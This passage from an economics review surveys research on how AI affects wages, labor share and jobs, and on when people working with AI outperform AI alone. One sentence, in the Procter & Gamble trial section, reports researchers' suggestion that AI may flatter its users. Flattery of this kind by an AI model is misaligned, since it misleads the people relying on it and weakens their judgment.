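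AI that diagnoses illness could have a similar effect in medicine. The United States had 760,000 physicians and surgeons in 2021, with median pay above $200,000, and 3 million registered nurses. Agrawal and colleagues expect automated diagnosis to hurt many doctors but to widen the careers of nurses, pharmacists and paramedics. Those careers would widen only if licensing laws let these workers act on the diagnosis.

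Agrawal and colleagues also argue that augmentation can increase inequality. Computers and the internet did things that people could not do, but mostly helped people who were already well paid, while middle-paid clerical and factory jobs disappeared. On this account, the effect on inequality depends on whose tasks a machine takes over and whose it improves. They leave open whether AI will follow the taxi pattern and whether its owners will have enough market power to keep the gains.

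They advise engineers to find the skills that earn outsized incomes and build machines that let many more people benefit from those skills. That is also a direction for AI, and arguably a more egalitarian one than protecting the value of existing expertise.

### Rising pay with a falling labor share

Even if automation reduces the labor share, the average wage rises when output per hour grows by enough to make up for it. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) assume competitive markets and constant returns to scale (doubling both machines and hours of work doubles output), and prove that the labor share that maximizes the average wage depends only on capital per hour of work. At that share, a 1 percent reduction in the share brings exactly 1 percent more output per hour. If the wage has a single peak, automation raises the average wage when the labor share is above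 that level and lowers it when the share is below.

Using data for the United States from 1954 to 2019 and for Japan and ten European countries from 1995 onwards, they then estimate that the labor share is above the wage-maximizing level in all twelve countries. In the United States, they estimate that a 1 percent fall in the labor share (from 60 to 59.4 percent, for example) raises the average wage by 2.4 percent. They attribute about 16 percent of American wage growth over the period to the falling share. In the other countries the share rose slightly, which they estimate held back wage growth.

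These estimates are much less convincing than the theorem. For the wage to rise by 2.4 percent while labor's share falls by 1 percent, output per hour must rise by about 3.4 percent. In the simple task model, automating 0.6 percent of tasks has that effect only if machines do them for less than 1/200 of what people cost, and firms would have automated such tasks long ago. The estimating formula also uses the logarithm of capital per hour in dollars or euros, so measuring capital in thousands of dollars would change the result and could reverse its sign.

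Autor wrote this paper a month before the pro-worker one appeared, but the two are consistent. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that automation can raise wages while reducing labor's share. They judge a technology by whether it makes human expertise more valuable, so they don't count a cable-laying robot as pro-worker even if average pay goes up. Autor and Kausik warn that wages can fall in some sectors while the average rises, and that a falling labor share increases inequality because a minority of people own most capital.

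The two papers differ on how firms behave. The theorem assumes competition, and Autor and Kausik say that wages would fall if firms were shrinking the labor share by using market power or by automating to capture workers' rents. Acemoglu and colleagues think some firms do automate to capture those rents. Even so, the theorem is a reason not to make a higher labor share the goal of AI policy, since measures that raise the share can lower pay.

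### Where displaced workers go

Average pay can also rise while people who lose their jobs do badly. *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that the damage is usually temporary. If fewer electricians can install the same amount of cable, the others can do something else, and the country produces more. The paper cites a government survey in which about 66 percent of workers displaced from jobs they had held for at least three years had found new ones. Among those aged 25 to 54, 74.5 percent had, and most of those back in full-time work earned at least as much as before.

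These figures show that displacement usually doesn't end a career, but Acemoglu and colleagues worry about the loss of expertise, not permanent unemployment. About a third of the displaced workers had no new job, though some may have retired, and the pay comparison leaves out people who could find only part-time work. The survey measures recovery from past job losses, which may be easier than recovering from job losses caused by AI if AI affects many occupations at once.

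ITIF is more persuasive about the quality of jobs. It cites research that found low satisfaction among cashiers, laborers and hand packers, and argues that these workers need machines that do more of the work rather than collaborate with them. It supports public spending on training and on help for people changing jobs.

Some labor advocates agree with Gans that redesigning AI is not the answer. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* blames slow wage growth on policies that weakened workers' bargaining position, and proposes strengthening that position rather than leaving wages to firms.

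### Whether governments know enough to steer

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, so no planner can collect it. AEI applies this argument to AI, saying that officials in Washington cannot know which tool would suit a particular repair shop and that a policy built around today's jobs may crowd out work nobody has imagined.

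In an October 2026 exchange with Gans about AI safety, Acemoglu wanted to confine AI systems to safe domains. Gans called this "anti-experimentation" because it would have prevented most of today's uses and left experiments to a few organizations. He would rather deal with problems as they appear. This approach works better for harms that are easy to see and reverse than for the slow loss of a skill that takes years to rebuild.

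Acemoglu and colleagues reply that governments already influence technology on a large scale. In the United States, public insurance programs paid for 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion spent on health care in 2023, and governments pay for 92 percent of school spending. Until recently, federal agencies funded about a fifth of all research and development, and they spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. After a 2009 law rewarded hospitals for adopting electronic health records and penalized those that did not, the share using them rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent within a decade.

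The health-records program shows that governments can change what organizations buy, but it does not show that they can tell which products will be good for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that the government lacks the necessary expertise. They suggest prize competitions so that officials do not have to specify the winning design, but doubt that American politics would tolerate the many publicly funded failures such contests produce.

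Hayek's argument is strongest for the millions of choices that businesses make about which tools to use, because prices and profits reflect what each business knows. It is weaker for the goals of advanced AI research, which only a few laboratories set. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, attribute that research's bias towards automation partly to the culture of computer science. Public schools and hospitals have to choose products whether or not the government has a policy on the direction of AI, and they need to know enough to choose well.

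## The case that strong AI will make complements short-lived

Advocates of steering AI and their critics mostly assume that people will go on doing a large share of the work. Some economists ask what happens if AI can eventually do nearly all of it more cheaply. A tool might then complement a worker only until a better version replaces that worker. Ride-hailing may be an early example. Apps such as Uber opened paid driving to people who didn't know the streets, but Acemoglu and colleagues note that driverless services such as Waymo and Zoox are now spreading across US cities and could put those drivers out of work.

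### How computing costs could limit pay

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the fullest account of where this leads. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic. The model assumes that developers eventually learn how to do every kind of valuable work with computers, including physical work through computer-controlled machines, and that the supply of computing capacity keeps growing without limit. An hour of a person's labor in any kind of work can then be replicated with some amount of computing. For some work, that amount may be so large that firms leave it to people.

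Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only if more of that work is done or its price rises without limit. Growing food, producing energy, moving goods and doing science are likely examples. Work is supplementary if its amount can stay fixed, at a modest price, while everything else grows. This might include crafts, hospitality and academic economics, though the boundary depends on what people want in the future.

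In the model, computers end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Suppose computers designed all products and people made all the deliveries. Computing capacity would keep growing while the number of people did not, so computers would design more products than people could deliver. The economy could grow further only if machines made deliveries too.

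Restrepo uses the same reasoning to answer an objection from trade theory, that comparative advantage would always leave some tasks to people alone. Two countries trading two goods gain even if one is better at making both, but when one country is much larger, it makes both goods and sets their relative price.

Computing costs then limit pay. Suppose a computer can copy an hour of a translator's work for $3. Clients won't pay a translator $4. If translators charge $2, clients bid the rate back up, because each hour of human translation frees $3 of computing for other uses. The rate settles near $3, however much translators used to earn. In general, the wage is A × α, where α is the computing needed to copy an hour of work and A is the value of what a unit of computing can produce. People who can do several kinds of work choose the one with the highest α. Supplementary work done entirely by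 people pays less than this limit, because firms would automate it if it paid more. Long training would raise pay only if it made the work more expensive to copy.

Total output equals a multiple of the sum of computing capacity and human work measured in units of computing, plus the output of any supplementary work left to people. Computing capacity keeps growing, but the size of the population limits both kinds of human work, so the labor share falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all computers together could perform about 10^21 in 2023. By those figures, the world's computers matched only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. That suggests the labor share is far from collapsing, but copying a particular job may take far less computing than copying a brain.

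*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also predicts a steep fall in the labor share. It adds that the effect on unemployment depends on progress in robotics and on how many people would work for very low pay.

### Why workers may gain before they lose

As long as some essential tasks still need people, automating the others raises the value of those tasks. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) explains this through prices. Machines lower the price of whatever they do well, so most spending goes to things that people still do slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Corn sells for about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a pound of corn chips costs about $4. The difference mostly pays for processing, packaging, transport and shops. Computers perform vast numbers of tasks, but American businesses' spending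 on computer equipment and software peaks at around 4 percent of national output.

The article concludes that workers should hope any AI that takes over their tasks does them far better than they do. The table shows why, using the example of a repair that needs an hour of diagnosis and an hour of manual work. People earn $30 an hour for either task until machines can do both.

| Who does the work | Hourly pay | Price of a repair | Share of price spent on machines | Repairs that an hour's pay buys |
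|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do both hours | $30 | $60 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Software diagnoses for $27 | $30 | $57 | 47% | 0.53 |
| Software diagnoses for $3 | $30 | $33 | 9% | 0.91 |
| Software diagnoses for 3 cents | $30 | $30.03 | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| Machines do each hour for $3 | $3 | $6 | 100% | 0.50 |

If the software is only slightly cheaper than a person, its owner gets nearly half the price of a repair, and an hour's pay buys only about 5 percent more repairs than before. If the software is almost free, the manual worker gets nearly all of the price, and an hour's pay buys twice as many repairs.

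The table assumes that people who used to diagnose faults immediately find manual work at $30 an hour. In the second row, less than three weeks without a job would cancel a displaced worker's gain for the year. AI Frontiers accepts that such moves can be slow and painful. In England in 1830, farm laborers rioted after threshing machines took away their winter work, though there were few riots in areas with other jobs.

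The article relies heavily on the history of farming. Agriculture employed 80 to 90 percent of American workers in the eighteenth century and employs less than 2 percent now, while real income per worker has risen about 25-fold. The computer age fits the argument less well. Computing became much cheaper between 1981 and 2016, yet labor's share of US national income fell from 58 to 52 percent, and its share in manufacturing from 74 to 46 percent, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. Automation was probably not the only cause, but cheaper computing was not enough to prevent the decline.

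Workers' gains disappear in the last row, where machines can do both tasks. Restrepo describes two ways to reach that point. If developers already know how to automate the work but computing is scarce, firms automate gradually, and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful but methods arrive one at a time, firms automate each task as soon as they can. Pay for a skill can then rise well above its old level while the skill is a bottleneck, and drop suddenly when its last task is automated. The high pay also gives developers a reason to automate that task next.

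### What a low wage would buy

In the last row, an hour's pay falls by 90 percent but still buys half a repair, as it did before AI, because the price of repairs has also fallen by 90 percent. Restrepo proves more generally that total wages, measured in goods, are at least as high after AGI arrives as they were before.

If 1 percent of workers, with a typical mix of skills, moved to a zone without AI and worked exactly as people used to, they would produce 1 percent of the old output. In a competitive economy, the move cannot raise total output, because workers are already where they produce the most. They must therefore produce at least 1 percent of the old output outside the zone, and competition means they earn what they produce.

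This guarantee covers total wages, so workers whose skill was scarce can still suffer large losses. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models workers whom AI replaces separately from those it complements. In the model, the replaced workers' wages fall in absolute terms even as the economy grows, though transfers from the complemented workers could leave everyone better off.

The proof also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would need land and energy, and the rest of the economy would compete for them. Someone who works 160 hours a month at $3 an hour earns $480, which may be plenty if rent falls as far as other prices but won't cover rent that stays at $1,000. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents combined would still rise. Tenants could still lose, because they pay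 rent and don't collect it. Restrepo also suggests treating computing capacity as a public resource and sharing its returns.

### When steering helps only for a time

Even if complements won't last, a government may want to encourage them in the meantime. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, ask when that is worthwhile. According to their 2021 draft, a government that can move money between people at no cost should let firms choose whichever technology produces the most, then share out the proceeds. If it cannot make such transfers, it may do better to accept lower output in exchange for technology that raises poorer people's earnings.

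The draft derives a tax or subsidy for each technology based on how it changes the pay for different kinds of work, who does that work, and how much an extra dollar is worth to them compared with other people. One of its examples of a helpful technology is the navigation system, which lets people who don't know a city drive for a living. Acemoglu and colleagues don't count ride-hailing as pro-worker, but Korinek and Stiglitz give more weight to poorer workers' gains, so opening a job to low-paid newcomers can count in a technology's favor.

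In the 2026 version, the benefits of steering grow as technology devalues labor, up to a threshold, and then shrink. As a rough example of the decline, suppose that steering AI costs 1 percent of national output and raises all wages by 5 percent. When labor earns half of national income, workers gain 2.5 percent of output. When it earns a tenth, they gain only 0.5 percent, and the government would do better to let firms produce the extra 1 percent and then distribute it.

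In this example, steering is no longer worthwhile once the labor share falls below 20 percent. If half of all redistributed money were lost, steering would remain worthwhile until the share fell below 10 percent. Countries with inefficient safety nets therefore have reason to steer for longer. Until the labor share reaches the threshold, falling pay strengthens the case for steering, because an extra dollar matters more to workers as they get poorer.

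Past the threshold, Korinek and Stiglitz would rely more on redistribution and steer technology towards human well-being instead of productivity. The 2021 draft argues that firms give too little weight to the meaning, identity and companionship that people get from work, because the market doesn't price them properly. An earlier version of *Steering Technological Progress* recommends steering technology in the short term while building new systems for the long term. Those systems would need a different tax base once labor income shrinks, a problem that Korinek and Lockwood (2026) examine in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*.

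The timing of full automation also affects whether an individual product is worth developing. An assistant for mechanics that costs $50 million to develop and brings benefits of $10 million a year pays for itself in five years. It is a good investment if full automation of the job is ten years away, but a bad one if it is three years away.

### How soon AI could replace expert work

Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, sorts forecasters partly by when they expect AI to complete many work tasks reliably. The "alarmed", including Korinek and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expect this within five to ten years. Amodei has said AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The "patient", including Acemoglu and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect it to take more than ten years.

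Recent tests of AI on office work support the worry that it will replace workers. OpenAI's GDPval test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that contribute heavily to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which took people about seven hours each. On a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model released in March 2026, as good as or better than a professional's 83 percent of the time. Developers have released stronger models since. Top engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic say they have automated almost all of their coding.

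These results weaken any forecast that assumes AI cannot do expert desk work, as well as Acemoglu and colleagues' argument that AI is usually better suited to collaborating with experts than to replacing them. GPT-5.4 was far from flawless, but it did at least as well as the professionals on most of the tasks.

GDPval tests assignments that somebody else has defined. Much of an expert's job is working out what needs doing, persuading other people and taking responsibility when things go wrong. High scores therefore don't show that a firm could do without the expert.

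Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends less on AI's limitations than on how quickly it is developed and adopted. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that economic effects will take decades because new methods, useful applications and widespread adoption each move at their own pace. Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that the disappointing release of GPT-5 won them new supporters, and suggested in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these supporters may have misunderstood the thesis.

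Radiology is one of their examples. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would clearly outperform them within five years. Forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan notes that this doesn't seem to be because of any particular task that radiologists are known to do better than AI. Jobs may therefore be more than bundles of tasks. But radiology is only one case, and licensing rules protect doctors more than they protect most office workers.

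Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this position as AI has improved. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) grants that a break such as recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems, could overturn it, but he expects no laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work suddenly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called advanced AI transformative but said that how fast people and organizations change would limit its effects more than how fast the technology improves.

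That is a good reason to expect established firms to adopt AI slowly, but a weaker reason to expect their workers to be safe, because a new company built around AI has no old organization to change. Tawil reports the alarmed view that competition from such companies could speed up layoffs. How long complements last may therefore depend more on whether customers and regulators let new competitors take business from a bank or law firm than on how quickly that firm reorganizes.

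Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI. In Restrepo's model, computers could eventually do this too. People would keep the work only if they improved on what AI did alone or if the law required a person. Experiments with human-AI teams can test whether people improve on AI alone.

How long AI tools remain complements probably differs a good deal between occupations. Accountants and programmers produce work that a computer can deliver directly, and AI already does well on tests of that kind of work. Replacing a nurse would also take robots that can place a drip, move a patient and manage emergency bleeding, which AI Frontiers describes as a distant prospect. A diagnostic assistant for nurses is therefore likely to remain a complement for longer than a drafting assistant for accountants.

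## When do people working with AI outperform AI alone?

An AI diagnostic assistant complements a nurse only while the nurse contributes something that the AI cannot. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI, but most compare people who have AI with people who don't. Those experiments show whether AI makes people more productive. To find out whether keeping the person adds output, researchers need to compare the person with AI to the AI alone.

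People working with AI can outperform people working alone and still do worse than the AI alone. Suppose claims handlers at an insurance company decide 75 percent of claims correctly on their own, an AI system decides 90 percent correctly, and handlers using the system decide 86 percent correctly. The system raises the handlers' accuracy by 11 percentage points, but they are still 4 points less accurate than the system alone. The company could make better decisions, and save the handlers' wages, by removing them.

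Human-AI synergy usually means that a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) uses a looser definition, the improvement over a person working alone. In that study, people's scores rose by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI. One of the two AI models scored below the typical person, so the gain with that model also meets the stricter definition. The gain with the stronger model, GPT-4o, may not, because a person working with GPT-4o can outperform a person alone without outperforming GPT-4o alone.

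### How good a person's judgment has to be

Suppose an AI system is right 90 percent of the time about whether an X-ray shows a fracture, a doctor is right 85 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 76.5 percent of cases and both are wrong in 1.5 percent. They disagree in the other 22 percent. The AI is right in 13.5 of those 22 percentage points and the doctor in 8.5. A doctor who always knew which answer to believe when they disagreed would be right 98.5 percent of the time.

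If the doctor replaced a random fifth of the AI's answers with their own, accuracy would fall from 90 to 89 percent (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 85). Overruling the AI in every disagreement would lower accuracy to the doctor's own 85 percent. The AI is right in about 61 percent of disagreements (13.5 ÷ 22), so the doctor must pick the right answer more often than that to improve on the AI.

The next table repeats the calculation for AI systems of different quality, with the same doctor.

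| AI's accuracy alone | Share of cases where they disagree | Disagreements the doctor must judge correctly to beat the AI | Accuracy with perfect judgment | Largest possible gain over the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 25.5% | more than 50% | 97.8% | 12.8 points |
| 90% | 22% | more than 61% | 98.5% | 8.5 points |
| 95% | 18.5% | more than 77% | 99.3% | 4.3 points |
| 98% | 16.4% | more than 90% | 99.7% | 1.7 points |

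The largest possible gain equals the doctor's accuracy multiplied by the AI's error rate, so it shrinks in proportion to that error rate. As the AI improves, the doctor also needs better judgment to achieve any gain, because the AI is right in a larger share of their disagreements.

Real errors often overlap more than independent errors would. For example, a blurry scan can mislead both the doctor and the AI. If the doctor were right in only half of the cases that the AI gets wrong, instead of 85 percent, perfect judgment would bring accuracy to 95 percent instead of 98.5 percent. Errors can also overlap less than independent errors would. A doctor who has examined the patient may know where it hurts, and that knowledge could be most useful in the cases where the image misleads the AI.

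To see how people handle disagreements with AI, researchers can ask them to answer a question, show them the AI's advice, and then let them answer again. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies with this design, including one in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions from video clips. The first answer measures the clinician's accuracy without help, and comparing it with the second shows whether the advice corrected a mistake or introduced one.

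### Gains over people working alone

There is strong evidence that AI helps customer service workers do better than they would alone. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large business-software company. An AI tool suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. The company introduced the tool in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet. The tool raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15 percent on average.

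Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most, in both speed and quality. In the 2023 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The researchers think the tool had learned what the best agents do and passed it on to the others, whose messages became more like the best agents'.

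*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found a similar pattern. The 20 percent of agents with the lowest customer ratings followed the AI's suggestions 39 percent of the time, and their average rating rose from 2.18 to 2.98. The top 20 percent followed the suggestions 18 percent of the time, and their average rating fell from 4.01 to 3.85. Some of this convergence would probably have happened without AI, since agents who start with unusually low or high ratings tend to move back towards the average.

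If most of the gain goes to novices who adopt the AI's suggestions, the AI may be supplying most of the skill, since a novice who copies a good reply adds little to it. Neither experiment shows how many customers the AI would have satisfied by itself, so the results are compatible with the tool eventually making agents more valuable or replacing them.

### What a second person added at Procter & Gamble

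*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 791 employees of the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. In a one-day workshop in 2024, the employees worked on real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Expert judges who did not know who had used AI scored the proposals.

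Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores typically vary.) The 0.37 gain is about 10 percent of the average score. AI also did some of what a colleague from another department normally does. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose market-focused ones, but this difference disappeared among people who used AI.

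The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it cannot show what the employees contributed, but it does show what a second person added once the first had AI. Average quality barely changed, from 0.37 for individuals with AI to 0.39 for pairs with AI. However, pairs with AI produced a proposal in the top tenth about 15 percent of the time, against about 8 percent for individuals with AI and 6 percent for individuals without it. The difference between the two AI groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and pairs require twice as many people. A company that needs one outstanding idea might still find the second salary worthwhile.

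Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's text in their final proposals, although they may have done a lot of the work through their instructions to it. Participants also generated five ideas each and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 percent for people with AI. The ideas that people with AI chose were still better, because AI had improved all five.

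Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI may flatter its users, or that people understand ideas less deeply when they did not develop them alone. Whatever the cause, the result casts some doubt on the hope that AI will generate options while people choose among them. People with AI chose better than chance, which would succeed 20 percent of the time, but worse than pairs of people without AI.

### Software developers' speed

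Trials with programmers have produced results in both directions, partly because the tools improved between them.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | 96 | −21% | Wide |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| METR, from August 2025: returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| METR, from August 2025: new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

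*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports the Google trial, in which engineers did a complex task of the kind they do at work. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, let experienced open-source developers choose tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In its first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), AI made developers slower, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent and believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20 percent. The developers knew their code well, so AI may have helped them less.

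In its follow-up, METR (2026) recruited more people and used newer tools, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. Losing such tasks removes the largest time savings from the data, so METR thinks the trial probably understates the benefit and calls its results unreliable. It was also hard to time people who started an AI agent on one task and worked on another while waiting.

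The first trial is still a reason to be cautious about surveys, because its developers were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up. In a later METR survey, from May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the earlier developers had been.

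None of these trials had AI complete the tasks alone. As AI agents do more of the programming, time saved per task becomes a weaker guide to whether the developer is still needed. If a task falls from 20 hours of human work to 2, productivity has risen tenfold, but that doesn't measure how much those two hours added to what the agent would have delivered without them.

### Experiments that also test AI alone

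The broadest evidence comparing people working with AI to AI alone comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which combines published experiments on people working with generative AI. It includes 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers, but only 171 of those effects come from experiments that also tested the AI by itself.

People with AI scored on average 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, a measure that puts different outcomes on one scale. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70 percent of people without it. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. On average, then, an employer would have got better results by using only the person or only the AI, whichever was better at the task.

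The same researchers reached a similar result in 2024 from 370 effects, mostly involving older kinds of AI, such as systems that predict or classify. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the pattern is unlikely to depend on a few unusual experiments.

Results vary widely around the average, however, and some combinations do achieve synergy. Excluding 8 outlying experiments out of 54 also reduces the shortfall to 0.20. Most of the experiments were too short to show whether people learn to use AI better over time or lose skills by relying on it. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so it also tends to miss the newest models.

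AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. A second AI system from a different company checked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors, though Vaccaro and colleagues say that larger independent checks are needed. Mistakes in individual papers are unlikely to explain the main result, which agrees with the analysis that people did by hand in 2024.

A team achieves synergy only if it outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. When the person is better than the AI, a team can fall short of synergy and still beat the AI. In those cases the employer has a reason to keep the worker but not to buy the AI. When the AI is better, falling short means that the worker is reducing the quality of the output.

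### Sharing out cases instead of deciding together

Having a person and an AI work on the same decision does not always improve it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a large experiment by Agarwal and co-authors, in which radiologists who saw AI predictions diagnosed more accurately only when they could combine the predictions with information about the patient.

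In later theoretical work, Agarwal and co-authors concluded that it is usually better to divide the cases, with the AI deciding those in which it is confident and people deciding the rest. Once cases are divided this way, showing people the AI's predictions adds little, because people underweight them and make less effort when the AI seems sure.

The X-ray example shows how much this can help. Suppose the AI is confident about 80 percent of scans and right about 97 percent of those, but right about only 62 percent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 90 percent. If doctors take over the fifth it is unsure about and get 80 percent of them right, accuracy rises to 93.6 percent. If doctors instead replaced a random fifth of the AI's answers, they would do the same amount of work but reduce accuracy to 89 percent.

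This arrangement requires the AI's confidence to be a good guide to its accuracy. It also leaves doctors with only a fifth of the original work, and that share shrinks as the AI becomes reliable on more kinds of scan. Synergy can therefore coexist with a large fall in doctors' total work, unless lower costs lead hospitals to order many more scans.

In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task also showed greater synergy than those in which they did not. The researchers did not randomly assign which studies divided the work, so the tasks that were easy to divide may have differed in other ways.

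### Which tasks show synergy

The kind of task also matters. In 2024, Vaccaro and co-authors found that teams of people and AI tended to do worse than the better of the two alone at making decisions, such as classifying images or forecasting demand. They did relatively better at creating things, such as text or pictures. A likely reason is that someone making a decision can usually only accept or reject the AI's answer, while someone writing a report can keep a good paragraph, rewrite a poor one and add a fact that the AI didn't have.

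In the 2026 analysis, AI improved people's performance more in experiments where the AI was better than they were, and its lead was widest in decision tasks. People who are well behind the AI can improve greatly with its advice and still do worse than the AI alone. A large gain over people working alone can therefore be a sign that the AI would do better without them. In 2024 the researchers had found that teams outperformed both the person and the AI working alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

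Explanations might help people judge when the AI is wrong. In the 2026 analysis, AI that explained its answers improved people's performance more than AI that did not. But *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which reanalyzed the 2024 data, found that explanations were associated with synergy only when people were also told whether their decisions were right. Without that feedback, explanations were associated with worse results than the better of the person or the AI alone. This makes sense because people need to see outcomes to learn when to distrust an explanation.

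Many experiments give participants no feedback, so they may underestimate what an experienced human-AI team could achieve. Feedback is also scarce in some workplaces. A recruiter who follows an AI's advice to reject an applicant never finds out how that applicant would have performed, whereas a programmer often learns within minutes that the code has failed.

People may also improve on AI when they can ask it questions and challenge its answers. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, people who worked with AI improved even on problems that the AI could not solve alone, so they were doing more than copying its answers. In a second dataset, where people received the AI's advice but could not reply, they gained nothing on the problems it got wrong. How well people worked with AI was only moderately related to how well they solved problems alone. The best worker without AI may therefore not be the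 best one with it, which gives employers a reason to test how people work with AI before deciding whom to keep.

### Why partial automation can be cheapest

A firm may keep people on a task even if they don't improve on what AI could achieve, because building an AI system good enough to work alone can cost too much. Li and colleagues explain how this works in computer vision tasks such as inspecting luggage and identifying animals.

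In their model, a firm that buys AI pays for the system and for whatever work remains:

total cost = wage × hours × (1 − share of the work that AI does) + cost of the AI system

A more accurate system does more of the work, but extra accuracy requires steeply increasing amounts of data and computation. Li and colleagues measured this by training image classifiers with different amounts of each. For a task with two possible answers, a small system could save 80 percent of the labor, while a system trained with four times as much data and a hundred times as much computation could save 91 percent.

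In a hypothetical example of how a firm would choose, a task costs $100,000 a year in wages and the AI costs nothing to run.

| Share of the work AI does | Yearly cost of the AI system | Total cost for one firm | Total cost for 100 firms sharing the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100,000 | $10,000,000 |
| 80% | $20,000 | $40,000 | $2,020,000 |
| 90% | $28,000 | $38,000 | $1,028,000 |
| 99% | $60,000 | $61,000 | $160,000 |
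| 100% | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |

A single firm does best to automate 90 percent of the task and pay people to do the rest, because going from 90 to 99 percent would save $9,000 in wages but add $32,000 to the cost of the system. A hundred firms that share one system should automate the whole task, because the last 1 percent costs them $100,000 in wages and only $60,000 to automate.

Li and colleagues find the same reversal in estimates for the United States, which combine their cost measurements with wage data and a survey of 3,778 people about the accuracy that 420 visual tasks require. If each firm had to build its own system, firms would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for 10.8 percent of the pay for visual tasks, with 8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. If one system could serve the whole economy, the share worth automating would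 rise to 99.6 percent, with 95.8 points from full automation.

Li and colleagues conclude that firms will often settle on partial automation rather than eventually automating fully. Their results support this for firms that build their own systems. But the largest AI developers sell the same models to millions of customers, and the same results favor full automation when a model is widely shared. Even where their economic model favors partial automation across an industry, AI does about 93 percent of the visual work on average.

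Firms that share a model still bear some costs of their own. In *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, Krass quotes two of the researchers, Neil Thompson, who describes a "last mile problem" of fitting AI into a particular workplace, and Martin Fleming, who says that full automation suits relatively few tasks. Visual tasks also account for a small part of the economy. Even with one shared system, the tasks worth automating with computer vision would account for less than 4 percent of all American pay, though language models can be applied to many tasks that computer vision cannot.

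Task complexity also affects how much work AI takes over. An AI system shared by firms in an industry would take over 24 percent of an airport security screener's working time, since most of the screener's visual tasks involve sorting images into a few categories. For zoologists, who may have to tell more than 250 species apart, the figure is about 6 percent, all of it partial automation.

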